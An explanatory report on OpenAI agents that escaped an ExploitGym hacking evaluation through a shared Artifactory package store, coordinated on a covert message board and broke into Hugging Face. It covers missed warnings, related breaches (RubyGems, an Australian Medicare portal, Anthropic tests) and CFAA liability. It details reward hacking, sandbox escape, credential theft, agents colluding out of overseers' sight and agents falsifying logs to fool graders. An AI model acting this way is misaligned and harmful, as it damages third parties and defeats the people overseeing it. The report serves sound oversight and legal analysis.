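# Legal and policy consequences of OpenAI's Hugging Face postmortems, as discussed on Lawfare

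## What happened at Hugging Face, and what did the Lawfare discussion say about it?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of AI agents when they got out of their test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own to complete a task. The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company.

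Two postmortems of the incident came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one, a technical report on what the agents did, why its defences failed and what it would change. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, produced it with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

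On 3 September the law professor Peter Salib discussed both postmortems with the host Kevin Frazier on Lawfare Daily, the podcast of Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Salib teaches at the University of Houston Law Center and co-directs the Center on AI Law & Risk. Frazier directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas. Their episode, *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (2026), by Frazier, Salib and Patja, partly retells the incident and partly argues for what the law should require of AI companies after it. The argument depends on the facts of the incident, and the two men, speaking partly from memory, got several of them wrong.

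### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for measuring AI models) that outside researchers built. Each task gives the agent a piece of software and names one flaw in it. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got inside. OpenAI runs ExploitGym as a developer evaluation, a test that an AI company runs on its own model, to learn the most a model can do before deciding what safeguards a release needs. For the same reason, it turned off the filters that stop its public models from doing high-risk hacking work.

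Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems and the internet. OpenAI deliberately left one opening so that agents could install ordinary software packages. It gave them access to Artifactory, a package store from the firm JFrog that OpenAI ran inside its research environment. Unlike the agents, Artifactory could fetch things from the internet. All the agents shared it, so one could leave text there for others to find. These notes grew into the message board, an unapproved channel inside Artifactory through which agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages and files.

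According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that same month. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence, among other things, and it rarely gave up on a task.

That trait was a poor fit for ExploitGym, because many of its tasks have no solution. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to break in the intended way. An agent stuck on one of these, sometimes with a budget for days of work, kept trying other routes. OpenAI classes the result as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Reward hacking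 is an old and common problem in AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, including cheating.

Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right answer to any task. They did not submit these flags because their instructions said that only the specified flaw counted, and because the research paper on ExploitGym describes a check on how an agent obtained its flag. OpenAI had not built that check into its own version, so the agents would have received full marks for submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of them looked for a way around the check.

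### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The first warning signs appeared in May. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations, having just rebuilt Artifactory after agents caused an outage. A few minutes after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents were back on the public internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. Late that evening, one agent, stuck on an impossible task, posted a request for help that became the first message on the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in these experiments.

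On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face had amended its account to make clear that the breach affected the customer's application, not Modal's platform. Early news reports had made Modal itself sound like a second victim. In late July OpenAI said that agents had entered four outside accounts during the Hugging Face attack, each on a different service, using login credentials they had found exposed online.

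Agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July. The day before, one had found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on the 11th, the agents got a production server to disclose confidential data, including more credentials, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine for the first time. Over the course of the attack, about 700 agents dropped other projects to join in. According to OpenAI, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

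Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them but do not know which one. The other agents carried on into 13 July. They copied source code and opened a draft change to one private code repository before Hugging Face locked them out. The draft change never went into use.

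The agents gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained full control of at least one underlying machine, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging platform. They obtained little customer material. Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprinted, lists five customer datasets, all with names or files that suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a closely related benchmark. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries. Hugging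 Face reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which gained the agents nothing.

The investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal test solutions, and OpenAI said much the same in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already had their flags and had decided their tasks were impossible. Their evidence is probably better, because they had some 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had commands and logs. But the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), too many for three people to read, so they left much of the reading to AI models and expect that they missed some errors. On either account, the agents were pursuing a test score. None of the investigators reports any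 sign that the agents wanted customers' data for its own sake or meant to do damage.

### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face went public on 16 July. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) the company announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure, that it did not know which model lay behind them, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI got in touch. It wrote as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected any of OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact under 16 July; OpenAI's own report has 17 July.)

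At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool exposed OpenAI's agents by flagging odd activity in the accounts attached to Artifactory. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs that afternoon, but had no reason yet to connect it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside account, so the two companies had been investigating the same incident. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) told the public that its models were responsible.

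The activity behind the 19 July alert was an intrusion into OpenAI itself. OpenAI describes it in a separate section of its report and does not treat it as part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. From 9 July, one agent had tried to place a doctored copy of a trusted software image in Artifactory so that a test machine would load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. On 19 July, agents took control of the machine running Artifactory and moved into connected systems. In a separate run that day, agents built on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left, and used them to regain administrator access.

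By the end of that day, agents had gained administrator rights over a research cluster and read 956 entries in the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys. They had also opened network entry points that may have exposed a limited part of the test infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says that none of this affected customer data or its products. Its responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and they shut down 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model.

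### Where the episode departs from the documents

The most consequential slip in the discussion is Salib's account of the discovery, because it bears on what OpenAI knew. Salib said OpenAI was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face told it that it was the likely attacker. In fact, Hugging Face published without knowing whose agents had attacked it, OpenAI's own monitoring later raised the alarm, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Salib's underlying complaint, that OpenAI missed the attack while it was going on, still holds. OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face had removed the agents and concerned other machines, and by then agents had been reaching the internet for eleven days.

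Salib was more mistaken about what he and Frazier call the "third wave", the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. He said that the public knows nothing about this episode and that OpenAI had given no details. OpenAI had given many, first in a talk at the Black Hat security conference and then in the report the two men were discussing. They were right that the METR and Redwood inquiry did not cover it, so the public has only OpenAI's account, with no outside check.

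Salib suggested that the impossible tasks may have needed internet access, which OpenAI had withheld. According to Wijk and colleagues, they were impossible because the flaw that the agent had to use could not be exploited at all. The makers of the benchmark had not intended this and could not easily have detected it. Salib may have been thinking of training tasks from May, in which agents did need files they could not download. The difference matters for assigning blame. In Salib's account, OpenAI set its agents a task and withheld the means to do it. The documented account is that OpenAI ran a benchmark with a known share of broken questions and gave very persistent agents no good way to stop.

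Frazier made a related error. He said that OpenAI had left the rule about showing one's work out of its instructions, so the agents were acting on their own assumption. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI did instruct agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that any other approach would count as a failure, but left out the check on whether they complied. The agents therefore broke a written rule, which reflects worse on them than Frazier's account suggests.

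Salib called the attack a total rout and said that, as far as anyone can tell, the agents got into every system at Hugging Face they could have wanted and learned everything they could have wanted about the grader. The claim about access is loose but not absurd, given the agents' administrator rights and the spread of stolen credentials. It would mislead anyone trying to estimate harm, though, because the companies list only 41 workers, four repositories, limited internal data and five customer datasets as affected. Those lists come from Hugging Face and OpenAI themselves, and no outsider has audited them. The claim about the grader is wrong. The agents lost interest in Hugging Face partly because they were finding nothing useful about the grader, and Wijk and colleagues saw no general method of fooling it emerge in the period they studied. Salib was also wrong that all 700 agents vanished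 at once. Many did, but Hugging Face evicted the rest.

### What Salib and Frazier argued

None of these errors defeats the argument, which is mostly about what the public would never have learned if events had gone slightly differently. Salib opened by saying that AI companies have no duty to disclose this kind of event. He said the OpenAI incident is only the worst one known outside the companies. Frazier had just listed others: three cases at Anthropic, a rival developer, in which models under evaluation got into real systems without authorisation, and one at the UK government's AI Security Institute. All of them became public because the organisation involved chose to publish.

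Taken literally, the claim that no reporting duty exists is too broad, and Frazier narrowed it near the end of the discussion. Some US states have laws on reporting AI incidents, but Frazier credited Mackenzie Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, with noticing that these laws probably don't cover this incident, because they generally require a certain amount of financial loss or a threat to human life. The two men ended up with the much more defensible position that no existing duty clearly covers an event like this.

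Frazier also called the present system of outside testing and investigation too small, too poorly resourced and too dependent on the companies' goodwill. His main example was the METR and Redwood inquiry. OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises and later extended that to six, did not pay for their work, and decided with them what they would examine. Salib added that far too few people have the skills for such work. He favoured mandatory reporting and a lot of public funding for investigators, and left open whether they should work in government or for competing private organisations.

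An inquiry of that kind starts only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Salib thought it plausible that the law should go further and require continuous monitoring by independent outsiders with wide access to a company's internal workings while it trains and deploys new models. He did not say who would pay, what the monitors could order a company to do, or how it would protect its trade secrets from them. OpenAI already had software that reads its models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these evaluations. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has an interest in that estimate, and made it in hindsight, after using the incident to improve its monitoring methods. The incident gives some support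 to monitoring in general, but whether the law should require outsiders to do it depends on how far one trusts companies to keep their own monitoring running.

Salib's most interesting claim, which counts against his own proposals, was that better oversight would be good but probably not sufficient. He pointed out that OpenAI employs capable people who did not want their models to attack Hugging Face, and the models did it anyway. Frazier had compared the evaluation to a car's crash test. Salib said the comparison worked only if the car knows about the test and conspires with thousands of other cars to fool the examiners. He made the same point about air accident investigators, who can learn a lot from a wreck but have never had an aircraft try to mislead them.

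The postmortems partly support Salib. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their set, in which agents had falsified the record of what they were doing, so that one command appeared in the log while another ran. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile, and an investigator who has only the logs would want to know which is right. Still, every falsification that Wijk and colleagues detected was a small and obvious trial, and the agents' reasoning about it was always directed at the automated scorer. Salib spoke of agents that know people are watching them, but the evidence so far is of agents trying to get past a grading program.

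Regulators may be more used to dealing with adversaries than Salib suggested. He compared AI with product safety, where regulators don't usually face one, but tax inspectors and fraud investigators expect the people they examine to hide things, and their rules assume it.

At the end of the discussion, Frazier gave Salib one minute to address whether AI systems are conscious. Salib replied that the question is very hard, but that the law can make progress without an answer. Some agents on the message board concluded that they could no longer earn a reward for themselves and used the rest of their budgets to help the others. Salib does not know whether they experienced anything, but he does know how they acted, and explaining that requires only a system that was trained toward certain goals and pursues them in a socially sophisticated way. He said that lawyers and legal systems think all the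 time about how to get capable agents to behave while they pursue what they want. He did not have time to say what such law would contain.

Neither speaker discusses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against computer intrusion, or asks whether Hugging Face or anyone else could recover damages from OpenAI. The closest they come is Salib's joke, in his crash-test comparison, that the cars go out and commit "a bunch of crimes" to pass the test. Neither says whether OpenAI or anyone who works there broke the law.

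## What warnings did OpenAI have before the intrusion?

Whether OpenAI broke the law depends a good deal on what warnings it had in the two months before the intrusion. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor must show that somebody saw the risk and took it anyway, while a negligence claim can succeed if the company merely should have seen it. OpenAI's report covers those two months, but it mixes events that staff noticed at the time with events that investigators later reconstructed from the records.

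### May: the first attempts to get out

The trouble started in training on 8 May, well before the July hacking tests, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access and could not open the files, so OpenAI had unintentionally set it an impossible task. After trying for a long time, the agent attacked Artifactory, one of the few tools it could reach. It used server-side request forgery, which tricks a server into fetching something the attacker cannot fetch directly. The attack failed but happened to leave a file in Artifactory.

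Four days later an agent that needed a protein database file reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. On 13 May other agents found similar notes and began adding their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory login. That day, two months before the break-in, another agent that did have permission to browse the web tried to find the same protein file. It used a Hugging Face user's access token that had leaked onto the internet.

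By 26 May the forgery technique was working, partly because agents had shared information on the message board, and agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory. On the same day, agents with access to OpenAI's controlled gateway to the web found six more leaked Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. One agent set up a small relay there to forward web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion, and these agents belonged to an unrelated research project.

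Around 26 May a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents getting onto the internet when they shouldn't have. This is the first time in OpenAI's chronology that staff notice anything. The next entry is a month later and mentions no response in between.

### The alert that did not stop the test

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a new flaw in an old part of Artifactory that renews access tokens. One of them sent the server a genuine renewal token together with a forged administrator's token whose signature was invalid. The server should have refused the request, but it returned a properly signed administrator's token, which another agent, running on the internal research model, used to create a permanent user account. Over the next eight days, the agents installed plug-ins that let them run commands on Artifactory, and they shared commands, results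 and credentials over the board.

Within a day, on 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries to connect to many machines to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

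Eleven days before the agents returned to the internet, OpenAI's own responders had identified the test, the board and the route, which is probably the most awkward fact in the report for OpenAI. A charitable reading is that the on-call staff may not have known how much control the agents already had. Agents on ExploitGym are there to hack things, so a port sweep could have looked like a noisy test behaving roughly as expected, and OpenAI says it discovered the administrator-level compromise on 5 July.

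Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory out of service. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found the unauthorised account, the plug-ins and the altered settings. They took Artifactory offline that day and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the parts of Artifactory that contained the flaws and restricted the kinds of request an agent could make. It also reported the vulnerability to JFrog. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw that neither company had known about.

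These fixes closed the routes OpenAI had found, but the agents could still communicate. On 8 July they rebuilt the board by writing their messages in folder names instead of in files, as before. OpenAI says the board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although one team had seen the board in May and responders had described it on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier reaction.

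On 7 July, the responders knew that agents on this same test had just taken over the only shared software separating them from the internet. Nobody could have foreseen the particular flaw that let the agents out, but another attempt was an obvious possibility. An attack on an outside company was harder to predict. The best clue was the agents' use of Hugging Face tokens in May, and nothing in OpenAI's chronology suggests that anyone had noticed it.

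### What training had taught the models

OpenAI also had evidence in its training records, but it had not searched them for this problem before the incident. When it later reviewed the written reasoning and actions from millions of past runs, it found that training had sometimes rewarded the models for going out of bounds.

In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, by sending inputs to a hidden copy and comparing the outputs. The agent found a way to write files into the environment that held the hidden copy, gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site so that the "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment and discovered that its browser was running with complete control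 over the machine. It gave itself the same control, used it to change the time and also earned a reward.

This sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal research model. Cheating in general also rose, though most of it was mild, such as looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want the model to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what training should penalise. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level overall, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

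The events of May are part of this history. OpenAI reports that the internal research model trained while agents could use Artifactory to leave messages and reach the internet, and it lists reaching the internet this way among the habits that developed during that training. A hole in a training environment is a security problem that can also change the model, since an agent that uses the hole to finish its task may earn a reward for it.

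ExploitGym then gave the agents many chances to use these habits. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved make up 22 per cent of the benchmark, and by OpenAI's figures each was about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as a solved task. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason, and OpenAI had given some of them far more than its public products allow.

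OpenAI did not know most of this in June. It found the patterns later, when it searched for them using methods it had improved in light of the incident. But it already knew about the general problem of reward hacking, having published on it a decade earlier. That makes it harder to argue that cheating by a very persistent model came as a surprise.

### What the benchmark's makers had already reported

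Some of the warning was public. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, introduced the benchmark in May, and two of the paper's authors were from OpenAI. (The academic authors designed the benchmark. The AI companies commented on the design, provided access to their models and helped to run some experiments.)

The paper reports separately how often an agent captured the flag and how often it did so through the flaw named in the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them by another route. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, 69 of them by another route. In those cases, the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw close to the intended one. More rarely, it decided that it could not exploit the intended flaw and looked for an entirely new way in, by reading the source code or, in a few cases, by running the program on many test inputs until something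 broke.

Wang and colleagues also warned that some of the tasks might be impossible, because working attacks are so difficult to write that they did not have a reference solution for every task. They found that two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often stopped early after deciding that the target was unbreakable. OpenAI had trained its internal research model to keep trying.

So by the end of May, a careful reader at OpenAI could have known that ExploitGym probably contained impossible tasks, and that strong agents sometimes tried unintended routes when they believed a task was impossible. But all the unintended routes in the paper involved attacking the target software, which the agents had permission to do. The longest runs also lasted only six hours, whereas some of OpenAI's agents in July had budgets for days. Predicting that an agent would leave the test and break into another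 company required a further inference.

OpenAI left out of its own version an AI judge that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent used the right flaw. In a trial with GPT-5.5 as the judge, its verdicts matched those of human experts on all 58 runs. The check was available and apparently reliable, but adding it might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents already behaved as if it were in place.

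### Was Hugging Face an isolated case?

OpenAI calls the intrusion an outlier, the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. "Unexpected" is hard to defend, because by 27 June the same test combined all three, and people at OpenAI had some information about each. Several other incidents bear on whether the case was rare, though most came to light only after OpenAI began investigating this one.

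#### RubyGems

RubyGems is the public store from which programmers install packages for the Ruby language. On 11 May, three days after the spreadsheet agent attacked Artifactory, the security firm Mend flagged more than 120 malicious packages there. Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* puts the total a day later at tens of thousands of packages from thousands of accounts. RubyGems stopped accepting new users while it cleaned up. At the time it looked like an attack on the people who run the service. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described code that tried to steal data from RubyGems developers.

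Four months later, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx published an investigation that blamed OpenAI's agents. The story broke on 11 September, eight days after the Lawfare episode. Willison (2026) reviews the evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or contact address, and an AI model appeared to have written the code. The packages also used similar tricks to fetch the same sort of files as a group of agents that had attacked disused wikis. OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. Willison finds this resemblance the most convincing evidence, which is reasonable because anyone can put "oai" in a package's details.

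The agents seem to have been doing research. Many of the packages exploited RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby software, and used its machines to collect public documents from UK government websites. In a code comment, one agent described its program as a "malicious crawler/exfil" for documents from Southwark, a London borough. Agents also tried to steal users' API keys, which let programs act on a user's behalf, through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until July. Willison could not tell whether they got any. According to *RubyGems Open Source Supply Chain Security and OpenAI* (Rietta, 2026), the investigators also found that the agents were still using RubyGems in June.

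OpenAI maintained that the tasks were benign, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. That describes what OpenAI asked for but leaves open what the agents did. The company was still looking into the findings on 15 September, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*. The investigators say that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison sees two explanations, both bad: OpenAI could not find the attack in its own records even after the Hugging Face intrusion, or it found the attack and kept quiet. If the investigators are right that the agents were OpenAI's, those agents were attacking an outside service before the message board existed. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack in May.

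#### The Australian health portal

The facts are firmer in Australia, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them. In June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time, the agent broke in and retrieved both public and non-public data. (The prime minister gave the date as 18 June, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reported. It was still the 18th in the United States.)

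OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

Nobody in Australia had noticed the breach, which OpenAI found in its own review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not contact Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email about 36 hours later, and word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public learned of the breach on 24 September. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.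 Four days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and for the company's handling of the response.

OpenAI had the Australian breach on file two weeks before it published its report on 26 August, yet the report's section on relevant earlier activity does not mention it. That section does include the relay that agents built on Hugging Face in May, which also came from unrelated work. OpenAI had one good reason not to disclose the breach publicly, because the vulnerability in the Australian server was still open. But that was also a reason to tell Services Australia at once, and OpenAI waited four weeks.

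#### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first public statement, and announced on 30 July that it had found three incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Willison, 2026) quotes a count of six runs out of 141,006, four of them against the same organisation and the earliest in April. One model got into a live database, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

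Alspach writes that the models escaped their test environments, but Anthropic says they did not need to, because a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the tests with it, had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that the models got into the organisations' systems through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords. Two of the three organisations did not know until Anthropic told them.

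The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. According to CyberScoop, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 also noticed the signs but concluded that it was still in a simulation, taking a system date in 2026 as proof. The newest of the three, an unreleased test model, stopped.

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth case in a set that its first search had missed. The case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then it had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. When it tested two newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, they took harmful actions much less often,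 but still at rates that Anthropic calls concerning. It is cautious about that result because the models took those actions only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated.

The UK AI Security Institute's case also involved Claude Mythos 5. The institute was testing the model's hacking ability when an agent did things it had not sanctioned. The institute's own incident report was public by 3 September, when Frazier mentioned the case. Anthropic plans to examine those transcripts separately.

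#### How rare is rare?

OpenAI's explanation accounts fairly well for the size of the Hugging Face attack, since hundreds of agents could not have pooled their discoveries without the message board. It accounts less well for why an agent would attack an outside system at all. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was working on a research question about health spending, and the RubyGems packages were apparently collecting council documents. Neither task required hacking. In both cases, as at Hugging Face, an agent could not get something by permitted means and tried others.

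Such events seem rare in any single run. Among hacking tests where Anthropic thought a model might have got online, its first search found about one in every 23,500 runs. But OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and even a far lower rate would regularly produce incidents across that many.

None of this could have warned the people who restarted the tests on 7 July, unless somebody at OpenAI already knew about RubyGems or the Medicare portal. The Anthropic cases happened before the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic had not found them yet. When it later searched its records, it took one week to find three intrusions. A similar search at OpenAI after 26 May, when a team had already seen agents on the internet without permission, would quite possibly have found the Hugging Face tokens.

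## Can an intrusion that nobody ordered be a computer crime?

In July, OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials, exploited software flaws and took information from another company's servers. Few lawyers would doubt that OpenAI employees who did the same had committed a crime. Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, concludes that the CFAA would probably prohibit all of this if a human did it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing around the end of September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment with the defendant's confession in it (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

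A prosecutor can't make that substitution. A jury can decide what an employee intended, and a court can then attribute that intent to the employer. But the agents are software, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to enter Hugging Face's systems. The CFAA mostly punishes people who break into computers on purpose. Its recklessness standard covers less than many of OpenAI's critics assume.

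### The elements of the offence

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986 and has amended it several times. The relevant provisions are paragraphs (a)(2), (a)(4) and (a)(5) of section 1030. A prosecutor must prove every element of at least one of them beyond a reasonable doubt.

The easiest element to prove is that the target was a "protected computer". The statutory definition includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which in practice covers almost anything connected to the internet. Hugging Face's production servers clearly qualify. A computer abroad can also qualify if its use affects US commerce or communication, so the definition might reach the Australian health portal.

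Lack of authorisation is nearly as easy to show. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, but a customer's right to use the public site doesn't extend to the company's internal machines. The agents held working credentials that belonged to real users. Orin Kerr, a law professor who has written extensively on the statute, restates his test for borrowed logins in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026). Someone who uses another person's password has that person's authorisation only when acting as that person's agent. None of the Hugging Face users had asked OpenAI's agents to do anything, so under Kerr's test the leaked credentials gave the agents no authorisation. Much of the intrusion didn't depend on credentials, since the agents also exploited flaws to run their own commands.

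The state of mind is much harder to prove, and it differs from one paragraph to the next.

| Provision | What the accused must have intended | What must result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Access without authorisation | The accused obtains information |
| (a)(4) | Fraud, through access the accused knows about | The access furthers the fraud and yields something of value |
| (a)(5)(A) | Damage, by means of a program or command knowingly sent | Damage |
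| (a)(5)(B) | Access without authorisation | Damage, caused recklessly |
| (a)(5)(C) | Access without authorisation | Damage and loss, even if the accused was careful |

Paragraph (a)(2) is the basic hacking offence. It requires no harm beyond obtaining information, and the agents obtained private code, credentials and datasets. If a prosecutor could show that someone at OpenAI intended the access, this would be the simplest charge to bring.

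Paragraph (a)(4) fits worst because nobody was trying to defraud Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat, but the victim would have been OpenAI, which was relying on the test scores.

Paragraph (a)(5)(A) doesn't mention access. A creative prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's staff knowingly started a stream of commands when they launched the agents. The prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended to damage Hugging Face's computers, and none of the investigators found a person or an agent that did.

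All three parts of (a)(5) also require "damage", which the statute defines as impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Many federal courts have held that copying data isn't enough, and copying was a large part of what the agents did. A prosecutor would probably point to the code the agents ran on 41 production workers and their full control of at least one machine, and argue that a system compromised in this way has lost its integrity. That argument seems reasonable, but OpenAI could contest it.

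### Why recklessness does not settle the matter

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the US firm Ballard Spahr, make the best-known argument for liability in *AI Gone Rogue*, published on 3 August. They think a prosecutor or civil plaintiff could argue under (a)(5)(B) that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk when it told a very capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately turned off the model's safeguards and left it a restricted route to the internet.

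Evidence published after the lawyers' alert has strengthened the claim that OpenAI saw the risk and took it anyway. The lawyers did not yet know that OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious activity to the same test on 27 June, or that OpenAI restarted the test two days after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state now alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing and missed warnings. If California can prove that, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody there saw the risk.

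But in (a)(5)(B) "recklessly" applies to causing damage. The accused must first have intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation. The provision fits a hacker who intentionally breaks into a hospital's network to look around and recklessly crashes the system that holds patients' records. If OpenAI was reckless, it was reckless about whether its agents would get into somebody else's computers, and (a)(5)(B) doesn't make that a crime.

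Paragraph (a)(5)(C) requires no fault as to the damage, so a prosecutor who could prove intentional access wouldn't need to argue about recklessness. The reason to prefer (a)(5)(B) is its higher penalty. An individual's first offence carries up to five years in prison if it causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year, compared with a maximum of one year under (a)(5)(C).

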